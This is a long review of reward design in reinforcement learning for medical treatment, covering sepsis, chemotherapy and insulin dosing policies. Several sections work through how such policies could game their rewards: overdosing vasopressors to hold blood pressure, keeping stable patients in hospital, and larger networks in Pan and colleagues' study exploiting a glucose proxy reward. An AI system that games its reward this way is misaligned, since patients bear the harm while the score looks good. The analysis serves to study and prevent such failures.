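The search for surprisingly good outcomes led to a man who had collapsed. Doctors ruled out a heart attack and found a large amount of fluid around his right lung and a mass in the lung that turned out to be stage IIIA cancer. They drained more than a litre of fluid, gave him antibiotics and vasopressors, and began to wean him off the vasopressors after 44 hours. The tumour remained, and twelve days after his data ended, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, partly because chemotherapy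 would have been hard on him. He received comfort care and died soon afterwards.

In all five simulations the patient was alive at 90 days. Two of them ended after four hours and another after twelve, although an average stay in intensive care lasts 3.3 days. The policy gave modest doses of fluid and vasopressor, which do not treat lung cancer.

### Advice based on a handful of cases

Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician does not suggest decisions doctors almost never made. The rebuilt policy often suggested such decisions. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where its recommended treatment was rarest, which together account for 26.2% of the training data. In those states, doctors had given the recommended treatment 1.5% of the time on average, or 6.4 times per state, just above the minimum of five. They had given the most common treatment an average of 154.5 times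 per state. That treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87, and in 49 of those the dose was in the upper half of the range.

These counts weaken the developers' reply that a policy biased towards untreated patients would not give more vasopressor than doctors do. If the 100 states are of similar size, the 87 cover more than a fifth of all recorded steps, enough to raise the average dose noticeably even if the policy undertreated the few patients in deep shock. The 49 large doses also fit poorly with the developers' suggestion that more patients might benefit from an early low dose.

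Choudhary and colleagues provide separate evidence that small samples are to blame. When they rebuilt their public version of the model and lowered the minimum number of cases per treatment from 20 to five, as in the AI Clinician, the best policy's predicted survival rose from 88% to 96%, although only 77% of the real patients survived. They suspected that the new policy relied on rare treatments that happened to have turned out well. To test this, they removed permitted treatments at random, 32 times for each setting, and recalculated predicted survival. The results varied more in the model with the lower minimum, as expected if its high score depended on a few such treatments.

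### Why very ill patients could leave at any moment

Small samples explain the unnecessary drugs but not the discharges, which Ji and colleagues trace to how the developers prepared the data. The records cover at most 20 four-hour steps, or 80 hours, and many patients were still in intensive care when their records stopped. The developers looked up whether each patient was alive at 90 days and added a move to the survival or death state directly after the last recorded step. Ji and colleagues call this "censoring with terminal rewards". In statistics, a record is censored when it stops before the event of interest.

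The model's probabilities depend on the patient's present state and treatment but not on the step number, so it cannot represent the fact that every record still running at step 20 ends there. Instead, it spreads those endings over all the steps.

In a hypothetical example, doctors give a high vasopressor dose 1,000 times to patients in one critical state, and nobody actually recovers or dies within four hours of it. In 50 of those cases, the dose falls in the last step of a record cut off by the 80-hour limit. Thirty of those 50 patients are alive at 90 days and 20 are dead. The model therefore gives every patient who receives this dose in this state a 3% chance of moving straight to survival and a 2% chance of moving straight to death, including a patient who arrived an hour ago. Over ten steps in the state at this dose, a patient has a 40% chance in the model of moving straight to one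 of those two outcomes (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The data correctly record that the 30 patients survived but omit the time between hour 80 and discharge, when doctors weaned them off the drug.

Ji and colleagues checked this explanation by simulating the doctors' own treatment, so that the learned policy could not be responsible. Short stays were still too common, and before step 20 the model's probability of an ending was higher than the real frequency. They also counted how many surviving patients left on a vasopressor:

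| Stays that ended in survival | On any vasopressor at the end | On a large dose at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training records ending in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Training records cut off at 20 steps | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Even the 4.9% is probably too high. The data give the highest dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who came off vasopressors early in the last step still counts as having left while on them.

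The cut-off records can't fully explain the 52.8%, since only about a tenth of their survivors were on a vasopressor at the end. The policy's frequent use of vasopressors probably accounts for much of the rest. If a stay can end at almost any step and the policy gives the drug at many of them, many stays will end with the patient still on it. The discount factor of 0.99 adds a small incentive in the same direction, because it makes survival worth 99 after one step but only 82 after twenty. Choudhary and colleagues removed the discount from their version to prioritize survival over speed.

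One fix would be to treat the cut-off stays as unfinished and count only actual discharges and deaths. The model would then learn outcomes only from patients who were discharged or died within 80 hours, and they are not typical of the rest. Adding elapsed time to the patient's state would avoid this problem, but it would spread already limited data across many more states.

### The check on average length of stay

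Jeter and colleagues had asked for evidence that the transition probabilities fitted the data. The developers' simulation of the doctors' policy matched the real death rate and produced stays averaging 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42 in the data.

Comparing average lengths of stay can hardly reveal the fault. Suppose every real stay lasts exactly 14 steps. A model fitted to these stays, with a single state and no record of elapsed time, gives each step a 1 in 14 chance of being the last. Its simulated stays will also average 14 steps, but one in 14 will end after the first four-hour step, 40% will end by step seven, and 35% will continue past step 14. The argument is similar for a model with many states, because its probabilities also come from counts in the same records.

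The developers' figures contain a sign of the mismatch. They report a standard deviation of 3.75 steps for real stays and 0.23 for simulated ones, but the 0.23 appears to describe the averages of 1,000 batches of 2,500 stays each. An average of 2,500 stays has one-fiftieth the standard deviation of a single stay, so individual simulated stays would have had a standard deviation of about 11.5 steps, three times the real figure. The mortality results support this reading, because the developers report that the death rate varies by 0.86 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 0.84 between batches of that size.

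In Choudhary and colleagues' version, even the average length of stay differs between the model and the data. Under the doctors' policy, it is 9.22 steps in the model and 13.27 in the data. They removed rare treatments, which may have contributed to the gap because the counts no longer match the full records.

The problem remains even when survival is calculated exactly. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a transition table, to Choudhary and colleagues' model. In that model, 63.3% of patients would survive under even the worst possible policy, and a neural network trained to give the best treatments reached the maximum of about 88%. But Gross found that the fluid dose from the previous four hours was the most important input to the network's choices in 93.4%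 of states. Gross suggests that the network may be continuing from the last dose without properly responding to the patient's condition, a weakness not visible in its survival score.

This may do no harm within the model, because the network's choices earn the maximum whichever inputs it uses. But it could matter for a patient who does not closely resemble any of the model's states. Choudhary and colleagues also followed the AI Clinician's data processing, so even an exact survival probability can include patients who leave too early.

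### Shorter time steps

Jeter and colleagues had also blamed the four-hour time step, which can hide a fall in blood pressure that doctors quickly corrected. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, used simulated data to show how serious such an error can be. They simulated a fluctuating measurement and an action that became more likely when recent readings were low, then estimated the action's effect after averaging the readings over longer and longer windows. With windows of 20 or 25 original steps, the action appeared to have the opposite of its real effect. Averaging had hidden the low readings that prompted the action, so the data preparation itself created confounding. The bias disappeared when the action did not depend on the readings, and a continuous-time model avoided it.

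It is less clear whether this happens in real sepsis data. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from the Boston database, using the same learning procedure. They scored each policy on data divided into each of the four step sizes, so that no policy had an easier test. They also used two versions of the learning algorithm, which modelled doctors' behaviour differently. The one-hour and two-hour policies had the best and most stable results overall when the model of doctors' behaviour was fixed, but the pattern changed when a neural network replaced it.

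The differences were small. On four-hour data, with the fixed model, the policies learned with one-, two- and four-hour steps all scored about 94.9 out of 100, compared with 94.4 for the eight-hour policy and 94.1 for the doctors. On one-hour data, the four-hour policy scored highest, at 97.6, but that estimate was based on the equivalent of only 26 patients. Shorter steps give a policy more chances to disagree with the doctors, so fewer records are useful for scoring it.

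This is weak evidence that four-hour steps do much damage, but the study was also unlikely to detect it. The doctors already scored 94.1, which left little room for improvement, and an estimated value cannot show whether a predicted recovery makes medical sense. Sun and Tang still give the survival reward at the end of records cut short by the 80-hour limit. But their policies use a summary of the patient's history, which might reflect the time already spent in intensive care, so the false discharges may matter less than in the AI Clinician.

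*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models sepsis treatment in continuous time instead of fixed steps, with continuous rates for vasopressors, fluids and oxygen. That could avoid the averaging problem, but a record that stops before the patient leaves would still be incomplete.

### Comfort care and the survival reward

Most of these failures are estimation errors. If a hospital gave the advised combination to thousands of patients like the woman, its apparent advantage would probably vanish, because patients on large vasopressor doses would not recover and leave within four hours. The reward does not need a separate term for weaning. If patients die because they leave too early, while still on the drug, an accurate model would predict lower survival. The man's predicted recovery was also largely an estimation error, since the patient variables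 did not include his cancer.

His decision to have comfort care raises a different problem, because the reward itself is wrong. Once he chose comfort care, the clinical goal was no longer to keep him alive as long as possible. A survival reward gives −100 for his death whether he dies comfortably or after another round of treatment he did not want. Discounting makes this worse by favouring a slow death over a quick one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a death twelve days later is only about 49, and in records that ran that long, better data would only help a policy to prolong his death.

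We can be less sure that this fault affected the simulations of his first days in hospital. Ji and colleagues suggest that his doctors may already have been aiming for comfort, but the decision they report came later, and he was receiving vasopressors and antibiotics during the recorded period. The developers had a rule to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but it could not have excluded him because it covered only deaths within 24 hours of the end of the data. A wider rule might have, but a hospital using a policy learned without such patients would still encounter them, and the policy's reward would still be survival.

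## Rewarding measurements: blood pressure, organ scores and tumour size

An alternative to rewarding survival is to reward the measurements that doctors watch from hour to hour. But rewarding blood pressure alone could lead to the vasopressor overdoses that Gottesman and colleagues warned of in their 2019 guidelines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy earns +1 for every four-hour step in which the patient's MAP is at least 65 mmHg. A moderate vasopressor dose keeps MAP at or above that level in 90% of steps, and twice that dose does so in 98%. Over 18 steps, or three days, the moderate dose earns an average of 16.2 and the double dose 17.6, so the policy chooses the double dose. If the extra drug causes heart damage that appears a week later, the policy's reward doesn't change.

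Better data would not correct this, because the policy really would earn 17.6. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, unlike the errors in the sepsis policies discussed so far. However, Gottesman and colleagues described it as a risk and did not report a policy that had done it.

### Why designers reward measurements anyway

A survival reward gives little information about single decisions because it comes late and deaths are fairly rare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used a cohort in which 2,315 of 17,898 patients died, or 13%. If a better choice at one point in the stay lowered this to 12%, a trial would need about 17,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A learning algorithm has to compare up to 25 treatments in hundreds of states, using a cohort only about half the size of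 that trial.

Survival is a noisy reward because it depends partly on chance. *medR* notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. Blood pressure, by contrast, responds quickly to a vasopressor and is measured many times in each patient.

According to Riachi and colleagues, survival rewards are simpler and less prone to misspecification, but an algorithm needs more data to learn from them, and off-policy estimates vary more. A designer who adds a process reward therefore accepts a greater risk of misspecification in the hope of reducing estimation error.

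### SOFA and lactate rewards

Raghu and colleagues, who included two of the AI Clinician's developers, combined both kinds of reward. Their reward for each four-hour step was

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The square bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The tanh function limits any change to the range from −1 to 1, so lactate can't raise or lower the reward by more than 2 in one step. At the end of the stay, the policy received +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. The researchers tried several sets of constants and wanted the intermediate rewards not to outweigh the final one.

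The constants make the reward depend mainly on lactate. When lactate is measured in mmol/L, its usual unit, a fall of 1 earns 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. A policy would have to lower the SOFA score by about 12 points to earn as much.

The tanh function can also reward a policy for a sharp rise in lactate followed by a slower fall. If a patient's lactate jumps by 6 in one step and then falls by 2 in each of the next three, the jump subtracts 2.0 from the reward and the falls add 5.8, ignoring discounting. The policy gains 3.8, a quarter of the reward for survival, even though the lactate is back where it started and the rise did the patient no good. The first term has a smaller fault of the same kind. A policy loses 0.25 if a patient's SOFA score stays at 8 for ten steps, but nothing if the score alternates between 8 and 9. A reward that measured only net improvement would have neither fault, though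 nobody has shown that a policy exploits either one.

A SOFA reward also penalises the treatment itself. In the original version of the score, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point for circulation, and a patient on a high dose gets 4, because needing the drug is a sign of severity. A policy that starts a high dose therefore loses reward at once, even if the drug works. It regains the reward when the patient comes off the drug, so the reward at least favours weaning patients before discharge.

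Raghu and colleagues' policy, like doctors, recommended vasopressors sparingly for patients with SOFA scores up to 15. Above 15, doctors used them much more, but the policy recommended lower doses than doctors gave. The researchers attributed this to the small number of such patients and advised against relying on the policy for them. So policies still undertreated the sickest patients when the reward included measurements at every step. This would be expected if the cause is too few cases and confounding by severity, although the reward's penalty for vasopressors may have contributed.

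Later designs use similar components with different weights. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) rewards 90-day survival as well as falls in SOFA and lactate over one and two steps. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts 0.1 for every SOFA point at every step, adds 1 for each point by which the score falls, and at the end adds 25 for survival or subtracts 25 for death. The per-step penalty can make a quick death score higher than treatment. Suppose a patient's score stays at 15 and the chance of survival is 10%. Six more steps of treatment subtract 9, and the expected final reward is 0.1 × 25 − 0.9 × 25 = −20, for a total of −29. If the patient dies at once, the total is −25. The discounted survival reward had the opposite bias, favouring slow deaths over quick ones.

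These rewards are still in use. For sepsis, *medDreamer* (2025) uses a reward of the same form as Raghu and colleagues'. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares its reward, learned from clinical notes, with rewards based on survival, on SOFA and lactate, and on NEWS2, a bedside score hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse.

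### Rewarding a fall in predicted mortality

A designer can avoid choosing weights for each measurement by training a model to predict death from all of them. In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a neural network estimates the probability f that a patient with given readings will die. The reward for a step is the fall in the log-odds of death:

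r = log[f / (1 − f)] before the step − log[f / (1 − f)] after it

If predicted mortality falls from 20% to 10%, the reward is 0.81. The designers used log-odds because the probabilities varied over a small range.

A policy rewarded for lowering the log-odds of predicted mortality may choose a riskier treatment than one rewarded for survival, because making a small risk even smaller reduces the log-odds a lot. Suppose a patient has a predicted mortality of 20% and can have one of two treatments. The first reliably lowers it to 10%. The second lowers it to 2% in half of such patients and raises it to 25% in the other half, an average of 13.5%. The second treatment would lead to more deaths, but its expected reward is 1.11, against 0.81 for the first.

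Another objection, from Riachi and colleagues, is that the network learned how likely patients were to die under their doctors' treatment. Under a new policy, patients with the same readings may have a different risk, and the reward doesn't reflect this. For example, a raised blood pressure may predict survival in patients who reached it on a modest dose, but not when a policy used a very large dose to reach it.

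Two studies compared this kind of reward with longer-term ones on data from the Boston database. Liu and colleagues began with a reward for survival alone, then added the fall in predicted mortality, using plain probabilities instead of log-odds. This lowered the policy's average recommended fluid dose from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. The share of doctors' decisions that it scored as clearly worse than its own fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. Recommended vasopressor use fell overall in patients with sepsis or septic shock, although higher doses became slightly more common in those without shock.

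Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, used data from 7,956 patients, divided into one-hour steps. Their short-term reward was the fall in the log-odds of death within 30 days. Their long-term reward combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, in varying proportions. Policies trained on every version of the long-term reward gave high fluid doses more often, and one gave the maximum dose 40% of the time. The long-term policies also varied more when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

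These results go against the expectation that rewarding measurements leads to overtreatment. But Lu and colleagues' comparison was not entirely even. They trained five policies for each setting and kept one. For the short-term reward, they chose it by an off-policy estimate of its value. That estimate was not feasible for the long-term rewards, so they chose the policy with the highest Q-values, which favours policies whose Q-values overestimate their results.

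Both studies found that a short-term reward brings a policy closer to what doctors do. Doctors adjust treatment to short-term measurements, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a policy rewarded for improving those measurements should choose treatments more like theirs. This resemblance doesn't show that patients treated under the policy would live longer.

The short-term reward also did not make the policies sensible for every patient. In Lu and colleagues' severity breakdown, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores below 5. For the highest-risk patients, doctors often gave maximum doses of both treatments, but the policies rarely did. A choice unrelated to the reward had a larger effect. When the researchers left past treatment out of the patient's state, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every time point. They suggest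 that it could no longer detect the cumulative harm from earlier treatment.

### Short-term or long-term reward

In the dispute over the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues argued that the reward should include blood pressure, because fluids and vasopressors treat episodes of low pressure and not the underlying cause of sepsis. They said that a program rewarded only for survival cannot learn how the drugs relate to blood pressure, and may give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal.

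This overstates the problem, because blood pressure was among the variables that defined the AI Clinician's states. Its model therefore included the drug's effect on pressure, though the four-hour steps blurred it. The critics also accused the developers of inconsistency, because the developers' own recent commentary had objected to leaving out intermediate rewards. If the critics meant the 2019 guidelines, the charge is weak, because those guidelines allow for both short-term and long-term rewards but give a reward for blood pressure alone as their example of a bad one.

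Komorowski and colleagues replied that experienced doctors often warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". They cited randomised trials as evidence that different blood pressure targets in sepsis had made no difference to mortality. They also cited randomised trials, two on blood pressure, one on urine output and one on oxygenation, as evidence that pursuing better short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival.

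The claims about blood pressure do not fit together well. If mortality was the same whichever target doctors aimed for, a higher target neither prevented deaths nor caused them. That makes blood pressure a poor thing to maximise, since a policy could keep raising it with more drug and save nobody, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that patients die because doctors improve their readings. CAST, a trial of heart rhythm drugs, is much clearer evidence for that claim, though in a different disease.

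Trials of blood pressure targets also can't settle the critics' complaint. The critics' example was a patient who spent hours below 65 mmHg while their rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. In the trials, both groups have a target and doctors treat patients who fall below it, so the results don't show what happens without one. The trials are therefore evidence against rewarding ever higher pressure, but they are consistent with penalising a policy for leaving a patient far below any accepted target.

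The right time horizon for a survival reward is also debatable. *medR* uses survival to the end of intensive care for its comparisons and rejects 90-day survival, arguing that a program should be judged only on outcomes it can control. If a patient died 60 days after discharge, the program might learn that stabilising and discharging them was a mistake. This concern about noise is reasonable, but a reward that stops at discharge would miss treatment harms that appear later.

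### Loitering in the normal range

A process reward can also give a policy a reason to keep a patient in hospital. Suppose a policy earns +1 for every step in which the patient's readings are in the normal range and +10 at discharge, with a discount factor of 0.99. The patient is already stable. If she goes home after five steps, the return is

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 0.99⁵ × 10 = 4.9 + 9.5 = 14.4

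If she is still there after 20 steps, the twenty rewards add up to 18.2, and the total passes 14.4 at the sixteenth step. So the policy does better by never sending her home.

Raising the discharge bonus helps only if the bonus exceeds 100, the value of staying in the normal range for ever. A policy that discharges the patient now earns the bonus B, while one that waits one more step earns 1 + 0.99B. The two are equal when B is 100, which is the AI Clinician's reward for survival.

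The problem arises from rewarding a state instead of an improvement. Raghu and colleagues base most of their reward on changes and give a small penalty when an abnormal SOFA score stays the same, so a policy gets no such bonus for an unchanged score. *medDreamer*'s reward for ventilated patients is closer to the example, since it encourages keeping oxygen saturation and blood pressure within accepted ranges.

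The sepsis policies could act on this incentive only indirectly, because they choose doses of fluid and vasopressor and cannot discharge a patient or keep one in hospital. To prolong a stay, they would have to treat in a way that keeps the readings normal without letting the patient recover.

### Potential-based shaping

The standard remedy is to pay for changes in a score Φ of the patient's condition, using the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that leaves the best policy unchanged. This is called potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. Over three steps, the discounted rewards add up to

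(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and disappears. For a stay of T steps, the same cancellation gives

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is called a telescoping sum. Designers normally set the final potential to zero, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), the same amount for every policy. The shaping reward can still help the algorithm learn sooner which steps went well.

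In the loitering example, suppose Φ is 1 in the normal range and 0 after discharge, and the shaping reward replaces the +1 rewards. Each extra step in the normal range then earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Loitering no longer increases the total reward, since going home after five steps earns 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and staying for 20 steps earns −0.18.

*medR* uses this formula for a different purpose. Its reward is the shaping term minus a charge for treatment:

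r = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) − λC(aₜ)

C is a penalty that increases with dose, and λ sets its weight. A language model writes the program code for Φ and C. There is no separate reward for survival, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged is of no use here. If the final potential were zero, as is usual, only the penalty would remain, and the best policy would be to treat nobody. *medR* instead keeps the final potential in the sum. It also multiplies Φ by a factor that shrinks during the stay, halving every 48 hours in its sample reward for sepsis. The paper claims that this mathematically forces a policy to stabilise patients early.

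The telescoping sum does not support that claim. A full sepsis record runs from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after it, in 72 one-hour steps. Suppose two patients both start with a score of 0.3 and finish at hour 72 with readings worth 0.9 before the time factor, but one recovered at hour 6 and the other at hour 70. Both earn the same shaping reward, because all the scores between the first and last cancel, along with their time factors. Discounting also slightly favours delaying treatment, since the penalty for a dose at hour 60 is only 55% of the penalty for the same dose at the start.

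If the length of the stay can vary, the time factor replaces an incentive to keep patients too long with an incentive to let them go too soon. Discounting and the time factor together reduce a final score to 56% of its value at hour 24 and to 17% at hour 72. A patient who leaves at hour 24 with a score of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.02, while one who leaves at hour 72 with a score of 0.9 gives 0.17 × 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.15. The policy therefore scores higher for the patient who left half recovered.

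The penalty for treatment can also be disproportionate. In the sample sepsis reward, one hour at the highest vasopressor dose at the start of the stay subtracts 0.25, while a perfect score of 1 at hour 72 adds only 0.17. For a stay of that length, a policy that maximised this reward would hardly ever give the drug, however much the patient needed it. The trained policies were probably less extreme, because *medR* used an offline algorithm that keeps a policy close to recorded practice.

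### medR's comparison of reward designs

*medR* trained policies with its own rewards and with the three standard designs, on data from 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. It then estimated each policy's return by weighted importance sampling (WIS). A higher (less negative) return is better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
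| None (doctors' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Measurements only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and measurements | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, with GPT-4 writing the reward | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Rewarding survival alone gave the lowest estimated return of the reward designs in sepsis and ventilation. In dialysis, its return was almost the same as that of *medR*'s own reward, and the confidence intervals for all the reward designs overlap widely. In sepsis, rewarding measurements alone did nearly as well as *medR*'s reward, again with overlapping intervals.

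A more basic weakness is that the scores depend on a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which *medR* used to compare policies trained on different rewards. DeepSeek-R1 took no part in training, which avoids the most direct circularity, but the numbers in the table are not survival rates. If DeepSeek's reward also tracks measurements, it favours policies trained on measurements, and a policy trained to keep patients alive may score badly even if it succeeds.

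If the evaluation reward has the same form as *medR*'s, with potentials between 0 and 1, the shaping terms can raise or lower a score by at most 1. Nearly all of the doctors' very low score of −54.5 would then come from penalties for treatment, and the table would mostly rank policies by how little they treat.

*medR* also reports that the standard measurement rewards correlate poorly with mortality. It added up the reward each recorded stay would have received and compared the totals with death rates. With a good reward, mortality should fall steadily as the total rises. A reward that fails this check is a doubtful guide, but passing is weaker evidence, because the correlation may not hold once a policy is trained to maximise the reward.

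*medR* uses similar correlations to argue that policies trained on mixed rewards, which simply add measurements to survival, learn to loiter, collecting bonuses by holding patients in a safe state that does not improve. It scores each reward on whether its totals correlate with survival, with recent measurements, and with "competence", meaning improvement achieved with small doses. Mixed rewards often did well on survival and badly on competence. But these correlations describe stays that doctors managed. Nobody observed a policy holding a patient back, and a low competence score could equally mean that the reward ignores doses. *medR* also cites the low estimated returns of such policies in ventilation and dialysis, but in ventilation the mixed reward did better than survival alone, and in dialysis the two were nearly equal.

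*medR* chooses its reward from 20 candidates using these same three scores, so its lead on them is partly a result of that selection. Its developers argue that the scores can serve both purposes because they are fixed measures of recorded data and play no part in training the policy. This addresses concerns about training, but it doesn't remove the advantage of choosing a reward by the scores later used to evaluate it.

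The finding on doses is more direct. Policies trained on the standard rewards tended to give higher doses than those trained on *medR*'s, probably because the standard rewards don't penalise treatment, so even a slight improvement in the readings justifies a larger dose. But *medR*'s reward also differs from them in several other ways, and none of its tests removed only the penalty on doses. Such a penalty should also lower doses whether or not that is better for patients.

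It is hard to keep treatment out of the measurements. The language model was instructed to exclude any variable that directly reflects an intervention, to prevent reward hacking. It still chose the SOFA score for all three tasks, although that score is partly based on vasopressor use.

### Chemotherapy and the price of a dose

Chemotherapy shows more clearly why the reward needs a penalty for treatment, because the drugs that shrink a tumour also poison healthy tissue. Suppose a full dose shrinks a tumour by 10% in one cycle and half a dose shrinks it by 7%. A policy rewarded only for shrinkage always gives the full dose, because the extra 3 percentage points raise its reward and nausea, infection or nerve damage doesn't lower it. It would double the dose for one more percentage point. Only a limit on the available doses, or the loss of future rewards if the patient dies, would restrain it.

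A designer can make the dose part of the reward by subtracting a charge for it:

reward = shrinkage in % − λ × dose

If a full dose counts as 1, it scores 10 − λ and a half dose scores 7 − λ/2. The policy gives the full dose if λ is below 6, half a dose if it is between 6 and 14, and nothing if it is above 14. The penalty prevents reckless dosing, but the chosen dose depends on λ, which no tumour measurement can determine. Someone has to decide how much toxicity a given amount of shrinkage is worth, and two patients with the same tumour may reasonably disagree.

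*medR* presents its λ as equivalent to a limit on total treatment, and the two problems do have the same mathematical form when λ is fixed. However, a limit is easier to check in practice, because an oncologist can judge whether a maximum dose is safe but could hardly tell whether λ should be 5 or 7 without first seeing the resulting doses.

The dose is also a rough proxy for toxicity, because a frail patient may suffer more from half a dose than a fit one does from a full dose. Measured side effects are closer to what matters, but some appear only after several cycles, which brings back the problem of late rewards. The 2019 survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes careful reward design with expert knowledge as an elegant way to balance a treatment's efficacy against its side effects, but the clinical judgement still has to come from outside the reward formula.

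*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (Shiranthika, 2021), a master's thesis on colon cancer, collects some of the information this judgement needs. Its clinical database includes tumour size, an index of side effects with values set by the hospital, and an index of the patient's other illnesses. The thesis also simulates young patients, pregnant women and elderly patients with other illnesses separately, and learns a dose schedule for each group. Recording toxicity in the patient's state lets a program predict it, but the program has a reason to avoid it only if toxicity also lowers the reward.

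## Insulin dosing in simulated patients

Blood glucose readings show both the benefit of insulin and its main danger. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so many wear a pump that delivers it under the skin. The usual aim is to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L). Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. A patient who gets almost no insulin can also develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, within a day or two. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to seizures, coma and death within hours.

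Researchers develop and test most insulin pump policies on the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how meals and insulin change a virtual patient's glucose (*GUIDE*, 2026). They seldom learn these policies from hospital records. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal tests for glucose controllers (*Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, 2025). *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a version with 300 virtual patients, who differ in insulin sensitivity, sugar stores and how fast their stomachs empty. In the experiments described below, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets a new dose every five minutes.

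### How the risk score weighs low against high glucose

Most rewards for this task come from a risk score that is near zero at a healthy glucose level and rises on both sides. Kovatchev and colleagues published the best-known version in 2000. For a glucose level G in mg/dL, it has the form

risk = 10 × [a × ((ln G)ᵇ − c)]²

with a = 1.509, b = 1.084 and c = 5.381. The Magni index, a later version common in reinforcement learning, has the same form with a = 3.5506, b = 0.8353 and c = 3.7932.

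| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 84 |
| 50 | 23 | 56 |
| 70 | 8 | 25 |
| 140 | 2 | 0 |
| 180 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 22 | 18 |
| 400 | 57 | 56 |

Kovatchev's score penalises glucose readings of 50 and 250 about equally, although 250 is common after a large meal and 50 needs treatment at once. The Magni index penalises low readings more heavily, giving 50 the same penalty as 400. At the edges of the target range, it penalises 70 about seven times as much as 180.

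Even so, averaging the score over a day can hide a dangerous low. A patient who spends 23 hours at 140 and one hour at 40 has an average Magni risk of 84 / 24 = 3.5, the same as a patient who stays at 180 all day. The second patient is always within the target range, but the first breaks a clinical norm. A 2019 international consensus recommends that most adults with type 1 diabetes spend less than 4% of the time below 70 and less than 1% below 54.

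A reward equal to minus the risk can also favour a quick death, as a penalty for every SOFA point could in sepsis. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, the simulation ends when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. A policy with an average risk of 12 loses about 69,000 points over 20 days, while one that drives glucose down to 10 mg/dL within three hours loses less than 15,000. The second policy therefore scores better unless the designer adds a penalty for ending early.

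*The impact of temporal resampling* adds a constant to the reward so that glucose readings in the target range earn points, which increases the reward for keeping the simulated patient alive longer. But it then increases the positive rewards relative to the negative ones, so severe low blood sugar counts for less relative to time in range.

### Health as the proxy and cost as the goal

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable programs exploit a faulty reward more. They built nine pairs of proxy and true rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID restrictions, an Atari game and glucose control. For each pair, they trained policies on the proxy and then measured the true reward.

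For glucose, the proxy was a health measure based on Kovatchev's risk score. The true reward was the patient's expected cost for insulin and hospital visits. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient with little money, who might prefer the cheapest treatment to the least risky one.

They varied capability mainly by changing the size of two neural networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates their value. Depending on the setting, the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the glucose setting, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. They gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall, with insulin priced at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, so an extra 10 units a day would have to prevent a visit about every 14 months to pay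 for itself.

Pan and colleagues say that the larger networks also reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia, which is surprising because more insulin normally increases it. The larger networks may have timed their doses better, or the improvement may have been in the overall risk score, which also counts high glucose. A separate count of low-glucose episodes would have distinguished these explanations.

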